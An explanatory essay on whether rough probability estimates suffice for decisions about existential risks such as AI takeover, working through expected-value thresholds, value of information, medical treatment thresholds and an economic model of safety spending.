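# When rough probabilities are enough for a decision, and when explicit Bayesian and causal models of risk are needed

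## What a decision needs from a probability

Decision theory studies how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Its textbook cases are bets and insurance policies, where past records supply the odds. Governments, charities and research institutes also have to make choices about dangers that have no such record, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system that escapes human control. Estimates of these dangers are rough, and people who work on them disagree about how much this matters. Some choices are the same whether the probability of the danger is 2% or 50%. Others depend on the probability, on how the danger would come about, or on how much a given action would reduce it. Existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects, is a hard case for everyone in this dispute because the stakes are enormous and there is little data.

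### Credences and how to use them

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Holden Karnofsky, in *Bayesian Mindset*, finds his own with an imaginary ticket that pays $100 if the claim turns out true and nothing if it doesn't. The most he would pay for the ticket and the least he would sell it for, each divided by 100, give the low and high ends of the credence. His example is whether fully self-driving cars will be commercially available by 2030. He would certainly not pay $80 for that ticket, and he would certainly not sell it for $20, so his credence lies somewhere between 20% and 80%, and 50% is a tolerable figure to start from. A credence that its owner can place only within a wide band like this, or only to an order of magnitude, is a rough credence. (For human extinction the ticket has to stay imaginary, since nobody would be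 around to collect.)

The blog essay *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* argues that percentages do a better job than words, even for an event that can happen only once. "Unlikely" hides the difference between a 5% and a 25% chance of reaching Mars, and a space agency might well act differently on the two. "Very unlikely" fits both a crewed trip to Pluto by 2050 and one to the Andromeda galaxy. Some people object that a percentage for a one-time event is meaningless because it can't be checked by repetition. If an urn holds 400 white balls and 600 black ones, anybody can check the 40% chance of white by drawing balls, but there is no similar way to check a percentage for a landing on Mars.

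The essay adds that a credence does not show how much the person holding it knows. The credence is 50% for heads on a fair coin, for heads on a coin biased in an unknown direction, and for either outcome of a process about which a person knows only that it has two possible outcomes. People still disagree about whether a decision-maker should treat these three credences alike.

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The expected value rule is to choose the action with the highest total. Karnofsky applies this to a $10 travel insurance policy that would refund a $500 air fare. If the traveller has a 1% chance of using the policy, it is worth 1% × $500 = $5, so the traveller should keep the $10. At 2% the policy would be worth exactly its price, so buying it is the better choice only if the chance is above 2%.

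A conditional probability, written P(A | B), is the probability of A given B. In Karnofsky's example, the probability that unemployment falls by at least one percentage point in the next year is 50% if a certain bill passes and 20% if it does not.

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a credence should move when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

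The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose the traveller, who starts at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, reads that the airline's pilots may strike. If such news is ten times as common before trips that fall through as before trips that go ahead, the odds rise to 10 to 99, or about 9%, and the $10 policy is now worth about $46. A traveller who started at 5% would also raise their credence, but they would have bought the policy without the news.

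### What "P(doom)" refers to

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, though Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds that writers don't use the term uniformly. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, includes the case where humanity survives but its progress permanently levels off, perhaps somewhat above the present level but far below what technology would allow. Many people would not call that a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, consider extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people lose all real influence over the long-term future but may stay alive and prosperous.

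P(doom) is the informal name for the overall probability a person assigns to an existential catastrophe, usually one caused by AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes this probability as subjective and notes that there is no standard way to calculate it. Published figures range from well under 1% to over 99%, but they are often answers to different questions, so anyone comparing two of them first has to check that the questions match.

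One difference is which event people mean by "doom". Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reports that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. The 2023 guesses of Paul Christiano, who once ran a team at OpenAI on aligning language models with human intentions, show how much this matters (*Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*). He put 22% on a takeover by AI, and 11% on most humans dying because of one. He put another 9% on most humans dying for other reasons connected with the arrival of powerful AI, such as a more destructive war, and 15% on humanity ruining its future in some further way, such as a permanent dystopia. These guesses are consistent with one another, yet they give a P(doom) of 20% if doom means that most people die (11 + 9), 22% if it means takeover, and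 46% if it means any irreversible ruin of the future (22 + 9 + 15).

A decision also needs a probability with a stated time span. In September 2026, McGreevy (2026) reported one researcher's estimate of over 10% for the next decade in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. The philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* gives about 1 in 10 for existential catastrophe from "unaligned artificial intelligence" over a hundred years. These estimates are further apart than they look, because a 10% risk in every decade would give about 65% over a century. The events differ as well. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* points out that Ord's figure might or might not include a malicious group using an obedient system, or AI destabilising nuclear strategy. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) defines the probability more formally, building it out of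 four conditional ones, but anyone using the formula must still choose a time horizon.

In practice, the most damaging difference between estimates is whether they assume that people respond to the danger. Ord's estimate of one in six for total existential risk this century assumes that humanity makes substantial efforts to reduce it; under business as usual, he would put it at about twice that. Christiano has suggested 50% for an AI takeover if nobody made any policy effort to prevent one, and 22% with realistic efforts, though he adds that "no effort" is hard to define. Two people could both answer 5%, one because she thinks AI will be harmless and the other because she expects governments to intervene forcefully, and they would give a government opposite advice.

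### A running example

Suppose a catastrophe has probability p and would cause a loss of 1,000 units, on a scale that also measures money and effort. A programme that requires C units of money and effort would reduce p by one tenth, for instance from 20% to 18%.

Without the programme the expected loss is 1,000p. With it, the expected loss is 900p, plus the cost C. The programme therefore saves 100p and costs C, and the rule is to act if

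p × 0.1 × 1,000 > C

The decision threshold, the probability at which the best action changes, is p* = C/100. When C = 1 the threshold is 1%, and when C = 20 it is 20%. Here is what the programme gains or loses, after its cost, for a person whose credence is 2% and for one whose credence is 50%:

| Cost C | Threshold p* | Net gain if p = 2% | Net gain if p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | +1 | +49 |
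| 20 | 20% | −18 | +30 |
| 60 | 60% | −58 | −10 |

The two people's disagreement about the probability affects the decision only if the programme costs between 2 and 50. At a cost of 1 both should pay for it, and at a cost of 60 neither should.

The threshold is valid only if the 1,000 units and the probability refer to the same event. Multiplying the loss from extinction by a credence in "some kind of ruin" is a mistake, however carefully p is estimated. The threshold also depends on the size of the loss. If L is the loss and r is the share of the probability that the programme removes, the threshold is p* = C/(r × L). Bostrom argues that L is astronomically large, because extinction would also prevent all the lives that might have followed. His most conservative figure is at least 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, from which he calculates that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage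 point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. On that valuation, the threshold is close to zero for almost any affordable programme, unless r is tiny.

The programme in the example removes a *share* of the risk. If it removed a fixed two percentage points instead, it would be worth 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 units to everyone whose credence was at least 2%, and their decisions would not depend on p. With a real programme, the funder has to work out which kind it is.

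### Four questions that get confused

It is often much easier to judge whether the probability of the catastrophe is above a threshold than to estimate the probability itself. Someone who cannot choose between 5% and 40% can still know that the probability is high enough to justify the programme if it costs 1 unit.

A decision also depends on how much an action would change the probability, which can't be inferred from p alone. Bostrom mentions the possibility that a change in the state of the vacuum, starting in some remote galaxy, might one day sweep over the Earth. Nobody could do anything about that, so r in the example would be zero, and no credence, however high, would justify a programme against it. Spending money on a small risk can therefore make more sense than spending it on a large one, if the small risk is cheap to reduce and the large one can't be reduced much.

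A threshold helps even less when a funder must divide resources among several actions, because more than one may pass. Suppose p is 20% and the budget is 10 units. One programme costs 10 units and removes a tenth of the risk, which is worth 20 units. Another costs the same and removes an eighth, which is worth 25. Both are worth doing, but the budget covers only one. If they address the same danger, the second is better at every value of p. If one addresses AI and the other asteroids, the choice also depends on how the two probabilities compare, even when both are well above their thresholds. A funder who can split the budget also needs to know the marginal risk reduction, which is how much the next unit of effort would lower the probability of catastrophe, given what others have already spent.

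To answer the questions about change and division, people use a causal model, which describes which factors produce which others and lets one compute the effect of an intervention. Sienicki and Sienicki outline one for AI, in which a hazardous process has effects in the real world, the effects spread, attempts to intervene fail, a civilisation-scale catastrophe follows, and recovery fails too. Blocking an essential step lowers the risk along that path, though other paths may stay open. Sienicki and Sienicki attach no probabilities to the steps, so one cannot calculate r from the outline. A risk figure alone can also change for reasons unrelated to anyone's actions. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord gives two reasons for thinking that the existential risk from climate change has fallen since he wrote his book. Emissions are on a lower path than the worst one scientists had considered, partly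 because people acted. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change also narrowed its likely range for the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, as researchers learned that extreme warming was less likely than they had feared. Only the change in emissions is evidence about what climate policy can achieve. For the same reason, the probability of an outcome if someone imposes an action (its interventional probability) can differ from its probability given that one observes the action.

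People who accept this arithmetic still disagree about how much of it a decision-maker should do. Some think a rough probability is usually enough, because in most decisions the probability is far from the threshold where the choice would change, and more information is useful only if it could change the choice. Others think anyone who divides money and time, or compares strategies, needs an explicit model of how the danger arises and how each action would affect it. Critics of such models say they mislead where data are missing, because results based on guesses look like measurements. Some would keep a whole range of probabilities instead of picking one as correct, and choose an option that does acceptably across the range.

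## The view that a rough probability is usually enough

On this view, arguing over whether a danger has a 10% or a 30% chance of happening is mostly a waste of time, because few choices depend on the answer. Its defenders need to show only that a better estimate would usually leave either the decision or its results about the same. This is true if every plausible probability lies on the same side of the decision threshold, if one option is better whatever the probability, if the options close to the best one are nearly as good, or if finding out more would take more time or money than it is worth.

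### When the number cannot change the choice

When the programme in the running example costs 1 unit, its threshold of 1% is below the whole band from 2% to 50%, so a funder who can't estimate the risk more exactly still knows enough to fund it. She may care a good deal whether 2% or 50% is right, but she would fund the programme at either value. The band must contain every value she has reason to take seriously. If she left out 0.5% only because it was inconvenient, the decision is still unsettled, because 0.5% is below the threshold.

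Sometimes the best choice is the same whatever the probability. A laboratory choosing between two freezers for a dangerous virus, alike in price and everything else except reliability, should buy the one that fails less often, whatever the chance that an escaped virus would start a pandemic. That chance may still matter in deciding whether to keep the virus at all. It also matters when the more effective option costs more. Suppose a disaster has probability p and would cause a loss of 1,000 units. One programme removes a tenth of the risk for 10 units, and a rival removes an eighth for 12. The rival's extra benefit is 25p and its extra cost is 2, so it is the better of the two only if p is above 8%.

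### Flat maxima

A funder may also act on a wrong probability and lose very little. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973), in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, calculated how much money such mistakes lose. In one example, a person repeatedly judges which of two objects is brighter, earning one cent for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. Over many rounds, every credence from 0% to 100% that the first object is brighter comes up equally often. The best policy is to name the first object whenever that credence is above 50%, which earns an average of 0.75 cents a round. A person who uses a cut-off of 75% or 25% instead earns about 0.69 cents, or 8% less. A person who picks a new cut-off at random every round loses less than 12%.

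The loss is small because a wrong cut-off changes the answer only in rounds where the credence falls between the wrong cut-off and the right one, and in many of those rounds the two answers are almost equally good. A graph of earnings against the cut-off therefore has a broad, rounded top, called a flat maximum. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards remark that people had already rediscovered it, "with dismay, perhaps a dozen times". It dismayed them too, because it meant that experimenters who pay subjects for accuracy give them little extra money for being more accurate, and that decision theorists' efforts to elicit exact probabilities are "unimportant".

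Decisions about how much to spend behave similarly. Suppose a funder can make a programme any size, and x units of spending remove 2√x per cent of the risk, so that 4 units remove 4% of it and 25 units remove 10%. With a loss of 1,000 units the net gain is 20p√x − x, which is largest when √x = 10p. If the evidence supports a probability of 20%, she should spend 4 units. Here is what happens if she believes something else:

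| Probability she believes | What she spends | Net gain if the right figure is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.00 |
| 15% | 2.25 | 3.75 |
| 20% | 4 | 4.00 |
| 25% | 6.25 | 3.75 |
| 50% | 25 | −5.00 |

An error of five percentage points reduces her gain by 6%. If she estimates the risk at 2%, she loses four fifths of the gain, and if she estimates it at 50%, she would have done better to spend nothing. Flat maxima are therefore a good reason not to argue over whether a risk is 15% or 20%, but not a reason to ignore the difference between 2% and 50%.

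The brightness result also assumes that the credences are spread evenly. If every danger a funder faces has a probability between 1% and 25%, and she waits for 25% when the right threshold is 1%, she never acts and loses the whole benefit of acting. A loss of a few per cent can also be large in absolute terms. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards acknowledge that 1% of a billion-dollar decision is $10 million. If Bostrom is right that there could be at least 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, one millionth of the stakes is at least ten billion lives.

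### What it is worth to know more

When the plausible values do lie on both sides of a threshold, a better estimate could change the choice, but it may still cost too much. Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, put a price on information in a 1966 paper, *Information Value Theory*, which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprint in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. He imagines a clairvoyant who offers to reveal an uncertain quantity before the decision-maker chooses. The most that this offer can be worth is now usually called the expected value of perfect information:

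E[max U] − max E[U]

U is the value of the outcome, "max" picks the best option, and E averages over what the decision-maker thinks possible. The left-hand term is the average result of learning first and choosing the best option in each case. The right-hand term is the best average result of choosing now.

In the running example with C = 1, acting is best at every probability from 2% to 50%. The funder would act both before and after hearing from the clairvoyant, so the two terms are equal and the information has no value.

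With C = 20 the threshold is 20%. Suppose the funder divides her credence evenly between two estimates of the risk, 5% and 50%. Her overall credence in the catastrophe is then 27.5%, so acting now gains 27.5 − 20 = 7.5 units on average, and not acting gains 0. If she could first learn which estimate is right, she would do nothing at 5%, for a gain of 0, and act at 50%, for a gain of 30, which averages 15. The information is therefore worth 15 − 7.5 = 7.5 units. (She would learn which estimate is right, and not whether the catastrophe will happen.)

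A real study can't be worth more than the clairvoyant, and most are worth much less. Suppose a study picks the right estimate 80% of the time. If it favours 50%, the funder's credence rises to 41% and she acts, for an expected gain of 21 units. If it favours 5%, her credence falls to 14% and she doesn't act, so she gains nothing. The two results are equally likely, so she gains 10.5 units on average, which is 3 more than she would expect without the study. A study that was right only two thirds of the time would be worth nothing, because even a result favouring 5% would lower her credence only to 20%, which is not below the threshold.

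Howard's example shows that resolving a large uncertainty can be worth little. A company is bidding for a contract. Its costs could be anything from $0 to $1 million and the lowest rival bid anything from $0 to $2 million (the dollar units are added here), with all values equally likely. Its best bid is $1.25 million, which gives an expected profit of about $281,000. Learning its exact costs before bidding would add only about $10,000 to that profit, because its best bid would not change much. Learning the lowest rival bid instead would add about $281,000.

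In his example, learning both numbers adds about $302,000, which is more than the sum of the gains from learning each one alone. This is a problem for anyone who wants to dismiss questions one at a time, because a question that looks hardly worth asking can become more valuable once somebody has answered another one.

### Treatment thresholds in medicine

Doctors often treat patients without being sure what is wrong with them. Pauker and Kassirer worked out when they should, in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Let B be how much better off a sick patient is with the treatment than without it, and H how much worse off a healthy patient is with it than without it. If the probability of disease is p, treatment is the better choice when pB is greater than (1 − p)H, that is, when p is above

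1 / (1 + B/H)

If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%. A doctor who thinks the chance of disease is between 30% and 80% should then treat if no further test is available.

When a test is available, Pauker and Kassirer derive two thresholds. The doctor should withhold treatment if the probability of disease is below the lower one, treat without testing if it is above the higher one, and test and follow the result if it is in between. Suppose B is 9 and H is 1, the test gives the right answer for 90% of sick patients and 90% of healthy ones, and the test itself does harm worth 0.1. Testing is then better than doing nothing if p is above about 2.4%, and better than immediate treatment if p is below about 44%. At 60% the doctor should skip the test, because even a negative result would only lower the probability to about 14%, which is still above the 10% needed to justify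 treatment.

The threshold model is the best-established use of the idea that a rough probability can be enough, at least among people who study medical decisions. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) rank it among the most important advances in their field. They also report that doctors have not used it widely, because its thresholds seem implausibly far from the ones doctors act on. One reason for this gap may be that people do not maximise expected value. Another, they argue, is that the original formula does not fit a large class of cases in which the "disease" is the event the treatment is meant to prevent.

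A patient who has had one blood clot and is deciding whether to stay on blood thinners is such a case. Djulbegovic and colleagues compare the risk of another clot with the harm of the treatment divided by the share of the risk that it removes. This avoids counting another clot twice, as both the disease and the harm from it. If the drug prevents 80% of clots and causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients, and a bleed is as bad as a clot, the threshold is 2% / 0.8 = 2.5%. This has the same form as the threshold C/(r × L) in the running example. A patient who minds a bleed twice as much as a clot has a threshold of 5%. If both patients have a 4% risk, the first should stay on the drug and the second should stop, and a more precise estimate of that risk would not make their thresholds agree.

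Doctors who follow the usual formulas may also stop investigating too soon. Mungan points out in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that these formulas treat a test as simply positive or negative, with fixed error rates. Many tests give a reading on a scale, and the best cutoff between positive and negative depends on how likely the disease was before the test. Ignoring this makes testing look less valuable than it is. In the example above, a stricter cutoff for a negative result might make the test useful for a patient with a 60% probability of disease, because a negative result could then bring that probability below 10%.

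### The same argument about existential risk

On the forum LessWrong, harsimony has argued that finding out where P(doom) lies between 1% and 99% "doesn't change priorities much". According to harsimony, even a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century would make AI the largest existential risk, because other risks, such as nuclear war and pandemics, each seem to be below 1%. Harsimony adds that the list of useful projects wouldn't change much within that range either, since people would want to try as many approaches as possible, and quickly. *How should we think about the decision relevance of models estimating p(doom)?*, a question posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this as a one-bit answer, which gives only whether the probability is above or below a threshold. The forecaster and researcher Carl Shulman disagrees, arguing that setting priorities requires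 credible values.

The claim about priorities is weaker than it looks, because it depends on the other risks as much as on AI. If someone puts the risk from engineered pandemics at 3%, AI is the smaller risk at 1% but the larger one at 10%. Even if we knew which risk was larger, we still wouldn't know where effort does the most good, as Bostrom's vacuum example shows. The claim about projects is more persuasive, at least for research that needs few resources relative to the stakes and would be worth doing at any probability in the range.

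The philosopher Huw Price makes a more careful case for acting on rough numbers in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). He starts from a rule of safety engineering that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. In the running example, this threshold is C/(r × L), which falls as the loss L grows. He is criticizing a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Price argues that wrongly dismissing the danger would do far more harm than wrongly worrying about it, though he does not claim to know that it is real. He concludes that the burden of proof falls mainly on those who would dismiss the danger, much as courts put it on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so bad.

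His main example is the Space Shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals in its booster rockets, warned that the seals might fail in freezing weather. NASA officials objected to a delay, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and in January 1986 the shuttle exploded and killed its crew of seven. NASA's management said it aimed for a catastrophic failure risk of 1 in 100,000. Engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed for the official inquiry estimated the risk at about 1 in 100 launches.

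Those two figures differ by a factor of a thousand, and many decisions about the shuttle programme would change depending on which was used. But if waiting for a warmer day would have done little harm, even a vague warning about the seals was reason enough to wait. According to an engineer who was there, one NASA manager asked whether Thiokol wanted him to launch "next April", which suggests that he thought a delay would do real harm. At least part of the quarrel, then, was about how harmful a delay would be, and a better probability alone would not have ended it.

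Price suggests the accident rate of commercial flights as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI, a technology that could destroy humanity. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, that rate is roughly one in 10 million flights. The comparison is loose, since the aviation figure is a risk per flight and humanity would not be exposed to advanced AI in millions of separate trips. The limit also doesn't account for how much a precaution would reduce the risk or what people would give up for it. If a catastrophe would kill eight billion people and has a probability of 1 in 10 million, a precaution that removes a tenth of the risk saves 80 lives on average. That justifies a good deal of research and monitoring, but it would not justify giving up a technology that could save thousands of lives.

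Some people object that nobody has objective probabilities for AI, but Price replies that the *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials either. Risk managers often have to rely on imprecise and contested expert judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice.

The objection known as Pascal's mugging is harder to answer. In this thought experiment, a stranger demands someone's wallet and promises an astronomically large reward. However unlikely the stranger is to keep the promise, a large enough reward makes handing over the wallet the better bet by expected value, which seems absurd. Similarly, if the probability needed to justify stopping a project falls without limit as the possible disaster gets worse, anyone who can describe a terrible enough disaster could apparently stop any project. Price concedes the general point, and says that in practice people must rely on the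 expertise of whoever raises the alarm. He thinks the objection doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities people claim are very far from tiny.

*Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* gives him some support with an example from aviation. Engine failure causes a fatal crash less than once in a million flights, yet pilots train diligently for one, and most people find this admirable rather than gullible. The comparison is limited, though, because the training can prove useful over millions of flights, and a single attempt to prevent extinction has no such repetition.

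But even when disaster is likely, the case for an action can rest on a tiny probability, as Thornley (2026) shows in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, because what matters is the probability that the action averts the disaster. If P(doom) is 50% and a donation would remove one billionth of the risk, the donation has a one in two billion chance of saving the world. Thornley thinks that people who work on AI safety have a much better chance than that of making a difference. That claim depends on the share of the risk their work removes, which an estimate of P(doom) cannot establish.

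### A procedure for knowing when to stop

Aryeh Englander, who studies how to assess risks from AI, has turned the view into a procedure. It begins with the decision and goes into detail only where detail might matter:

1. Find the thresholds for the decision in hand.
2. Find the plausible range for the probability, using whatever data, models and expert judgements there are. A very rough range will do at first.
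3. If no threshold lies inside the range, stop. If one does, ask whether further analysis is worth its cost.
4. If it is, split the question into smaller ones and estimate those, perhaps by asking different specialists about each.
5. For each smaller question, check whether a better answer could still change the decision. Carry on with those that could, splitting them again if necessary, and drop the rest.

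If the thresholds are 10% and 90%, for instance, and every plausible estimate lies between them, the work ends at step 3.

In the running example, three possible programmes cost 1, 20 and 60 units, and the probability of a catastrophe plausibly lies between 2% and 50%. Only the 20-unit programme has its threshold inside that range. To decide whether to fund it, the funder splits the risk into two parts. She puts the chance that someone builds a dangerous system at 80% to 100%, and the chance of a catastrophe if someone does at 2.5% to 50%. Multiplying the low ends gives 2% and multiplying the high ends gives 50%, so the range is unchanged.

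Next she does a simple sensitivity analysis, varying one input at a time. With the second chance held at the middle of its range, about 26%, raising the first from 80% to 100% takes the overall risk from 21% to 26%, which stays above the 20% threshold. The risk varies much more, from about 2% to 45%, when she holds the first at 90% and moves the second across its range, so she studies the second question. If the study narrows that chance to between 30% and 50%, the overall risk is at least 24%, and she can pay for the programme and stop the analysis.

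If the study instead puts it at 22%, the first question matters, because the overall risk is 17.6% if the chance in that question is 80% and 22% if it is 100%. Howard's bidding example has the same problem. A funder who had permanently dropped the first question would have made a mistake. Englander's instruction to repeat the check helps only if the funder also rechecks the questions she has already dropped.

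Englander acknowledges that people who split a question may divide it badly, combine the parts wrongly, or leave out something important. These risks are part of the reason to check first whether splitting is necessary. He also admits that setting the thresholds is much harder than describing them. It requires some idea of the loss, the cost, and how much the action would achieve.

### Enough for which decision

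Even in the easiest case, a rough probability may not be enough if the effect of the action is uncertain. The programme that costs 1 unit has a threshold of 1%, assuming it removes a tenth of the risk. If it might remove anything from 2% to 30% of the risk, the threshold could be anywhere from 5% down to about 0.3%. A funder who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% then cannot be sure that the programme is worth its cost. Finding out how well the programme works would help her more than improving her estimate of the danger.

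The view holds up well for precautions that have small downsides and are likely to do some good, such as monitoring a danger or paying a few people to study it. Their thresholds are so low that most people who take the danger at all seriously already assign it a probability above them. But a government that pays for research on AI safety because the risk is "high enough" has not shown that the risk is high enough for strict licensing or a long halt to development. Each of these has larger downsides, so its threshold is higher unless it also removes correspondingly more of the risk. A probability can be enough only for a specific decision, and people arguing publicly about P(doom) often don't specify one.

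The Effective Altruism Forum question describes this gap. It gives an example of a rule, with invented numbers, under which a P(doom) below 2% would favour racing to build advanced AI with less worry about accidents, one above 10% would rule racing out, and anything in between would make racing a last resort. Such a rule would show how precise an estimate has to be, but its author had looked for one and not found it. The post also mentions the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who raised his own estimate of the risk from about 5% to over 10%. His main point, that the risk is disturbingly large, held at either figure. In the running example, though, the same revision turns a loss of 3 units into a gain of at least 2 for a programme that costs 8 units.

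## The view that dividing money and time needs an explicit model

A government that has decided to act on a danger still has to decide how much to spend, on which projects, and how soon. In the post *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy*, harsimony claimed that the exact P(doom) hardly changes priorities. Carl Shulman, who works on prioritization, disagreed in a reply, writing that he would happily take robust, widely credible values over billions of dollars for risk reduction. He argued that those values affect both the budgets for different causes and the delay a company or government will accept for safety testing.

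He also pointed to a case where the value determines what kind of work to fund. Karnofsky has argued that if it is very hard to make AI systems do what people intend, funders should spend their money on persuading the world to coordinate. If it is fairly easy, they might do better to speed up the developers most likely to act wisely. Some of the money spent under one assumption would do harm under the other.

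Harsimony answered that knowing how much one can change P(doom) seems more useful than knowing P(doom) itself. Most people who want explicit models would agree and add that somebody has to model that change.

### What a change in risk is worth

Harsimony's example treats AI as a single danger that humanity either survives or doesn't. On that assumption, cutting the risk from 10% to 1% raises the chance of survival from 90% to 99%, which multiplies the expected value of the future by 1.1. Cutting it from 99% to 90% raises the chance of survival from 1% to 10%, which multiplies the expected value by 10. Harsimony mistakenly claims that both cuts multiply it by 10, but is right that the starting point doesn't matter here, because each cut adds nine percentage points to the chance of survival. If surviving is worth 1,000 units, each cut is worth 90.

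The multiples do matter when humanity has to survive more than one danger. Taking one percentage point off the risk from asteroids helps only if people also survive AI. That reduction is worth ten times as much if the chance of surviving AI is 10% rather than 1%, but only 1.1 times as much if the chance is 99% rather than 90%.

One cut may also be much harder to achieve than the other. Going from 10% to 1% removes nine tenths of the risk, while going from 99% to 90% removes one eleventh. Which takes less money and time depends on what causes the danger and what people have already tried.

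To divide a budget between dangers, a funder needs to know how much extra spending would reduce each risk. Suppose she has 10 units to split between AI and pandemics. Either catastrophe would cost 1,000 units, and as in the earlier spending example, spending x units removes 2√x per cent of a risk. If the probability is 20% for AI and 5% for pandemics, the best split is 9.4 units on AI and 0.6 on pandemics, because a little more money would then do equal good on either. If she wrongly believes the AI risk is 10%, she splits the money 8 to 2 and loses only 2% of the possible gain. If she believes it is 2%, she spends most of the money on pandemics and loses 41%.

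So flat maxima protect her here too, up to a point, but only against errors in the product of the probability and the effectiveness of the spending. If she is right about both probabilities but overestimates tenfold what AI work can achieve, she makes the same kind of mistake as if she had overestimated the danger tenfold.

### How much to spend

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, treats the size of the budget as an economic problem. (Jones, an economist at Stanford, had earlier studied what risk of extinction might be worth accepting for faster growth. Here he assumes that people will build advanced AI anyway.) A representative person has income y, spends x of it on reducing a one-time risk of extinction, and consumes the rest. She chooses x to maximise

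u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

where u is the utility of consumption now, δ(x) is the risk that remains after spending x, V is the value of the rest of her life if she survives, and β discounts it because it lies in the future. She should go on spending until the utility she gives up with the last dollar equals the value of the extra safety it buys:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

Here c is consumption, and −δ′(x) is the marginal risk reduction. If s is the share of income she spends on safety, rearranging this gives

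s/(1 − s) = elasticity × risk × value of life

The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests that it is at least 0.01, and takes 1% over two decades as a reasonable benchmark for the risk. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, around 180 times the average American's yearly consumption. Multiplying the three gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so spending about that share of GDP could be justified, even without counting future generations.

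In slides for a talk four months later, Jones reached the same 1.8% from an elasticity of 0.1 and a risk of 0.1%. The result didn't change because the formula uses only the product of the two inputs, and one was now ten times larger and the other ten times smaller. Nobody has measured either input. Jones ends the slides by asking, among other things, what evidence there is on how effective such spending is.

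The elasticity also changes as spending rises, so Jones has to assume a shape for δ(x). He supposes that money can remove only part of the risk, and that each further dollar removes less than the one before. In his baseline case the risk is 1%, half of it is removable, and one year's entire GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. The first year's worth of GDP therefore takes a quarter of a percentage point off the risk, and a second would take off an eighth. The danger arrives after ten years. These are the best amounts to spend in each of those years, according to the model:

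| Assumption changed | Best share of GDP per year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A future generation as large as the present one also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

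The best amount can also be zero. This happens when even the first dollar costs more utility than it saves. Let ξ be the share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate, T the number of years before the danger arrives, and WTP the willingness to pay, which is the expected value of the lives that the removable risk threatens, measured in years of GDP. At zero spending, the benefit of a little more safety is roughly ξ × T × WTP for each unit of cost, so the person should spend nothing if

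ξ × T × WTP < 1

In the baseline case WTP is 0.6, and the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If any one of the removable share, the effectiveness of spending or the risk were one fifth as large, the left side would be 0.6 and the best amount would be zero. With the other inputs at their baseline values, solving the condition without the approximation gives a decision threshold of about 0.24% for the risk.

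Because all these inputs are uncertain, Jones ran the model ten million times, drawing them at random each time (a Monte Carlo simulation). The initial risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the removable share from none to all, ξ from 0 to 0.99, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the time until the danger arrives from 5 to 20 years. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. When he raised the upper limit on the initial risk to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

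The average is not a recommended budget, because each run calculates the best amount to spend for somebody who knows the inputs, and a government that doesn't know them has to choose one amount for all the cases together. But learning about effectiveness could be very valuable, since the best amount is zero in a third of the runs and a tenth of the economy in many others.

The amounts have a more serious problem. In the baseline case, removing *all* of the removable risk is worth 60% of one year's GDP, but spending 15.8% a year for ten years costs 158% of one year's GDP and removes only two thirds of that risk. The mismatch seems to arise because the equation counts the lost consumption for only one year of the first period, although the spending continues for all ten. If the cost is counted in every year, T drops out of the condition above, the left side falls from 3 to 0.3, and the best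 amount to spend in the baseline case is zero.

With that correction, the model's recommended spending is still 15.8% of the economy, but at a risk of 10% instead of 1%, and the threshold for spending anything rises to a risk of about 2.4%. People who put the risk at 2% would then spend nothing, while those who put it at 10% would spend 15.8%. Shulman wanted credible values to settle this sort of disagreement, though a better estimate of effectiveness could settle it just as well.

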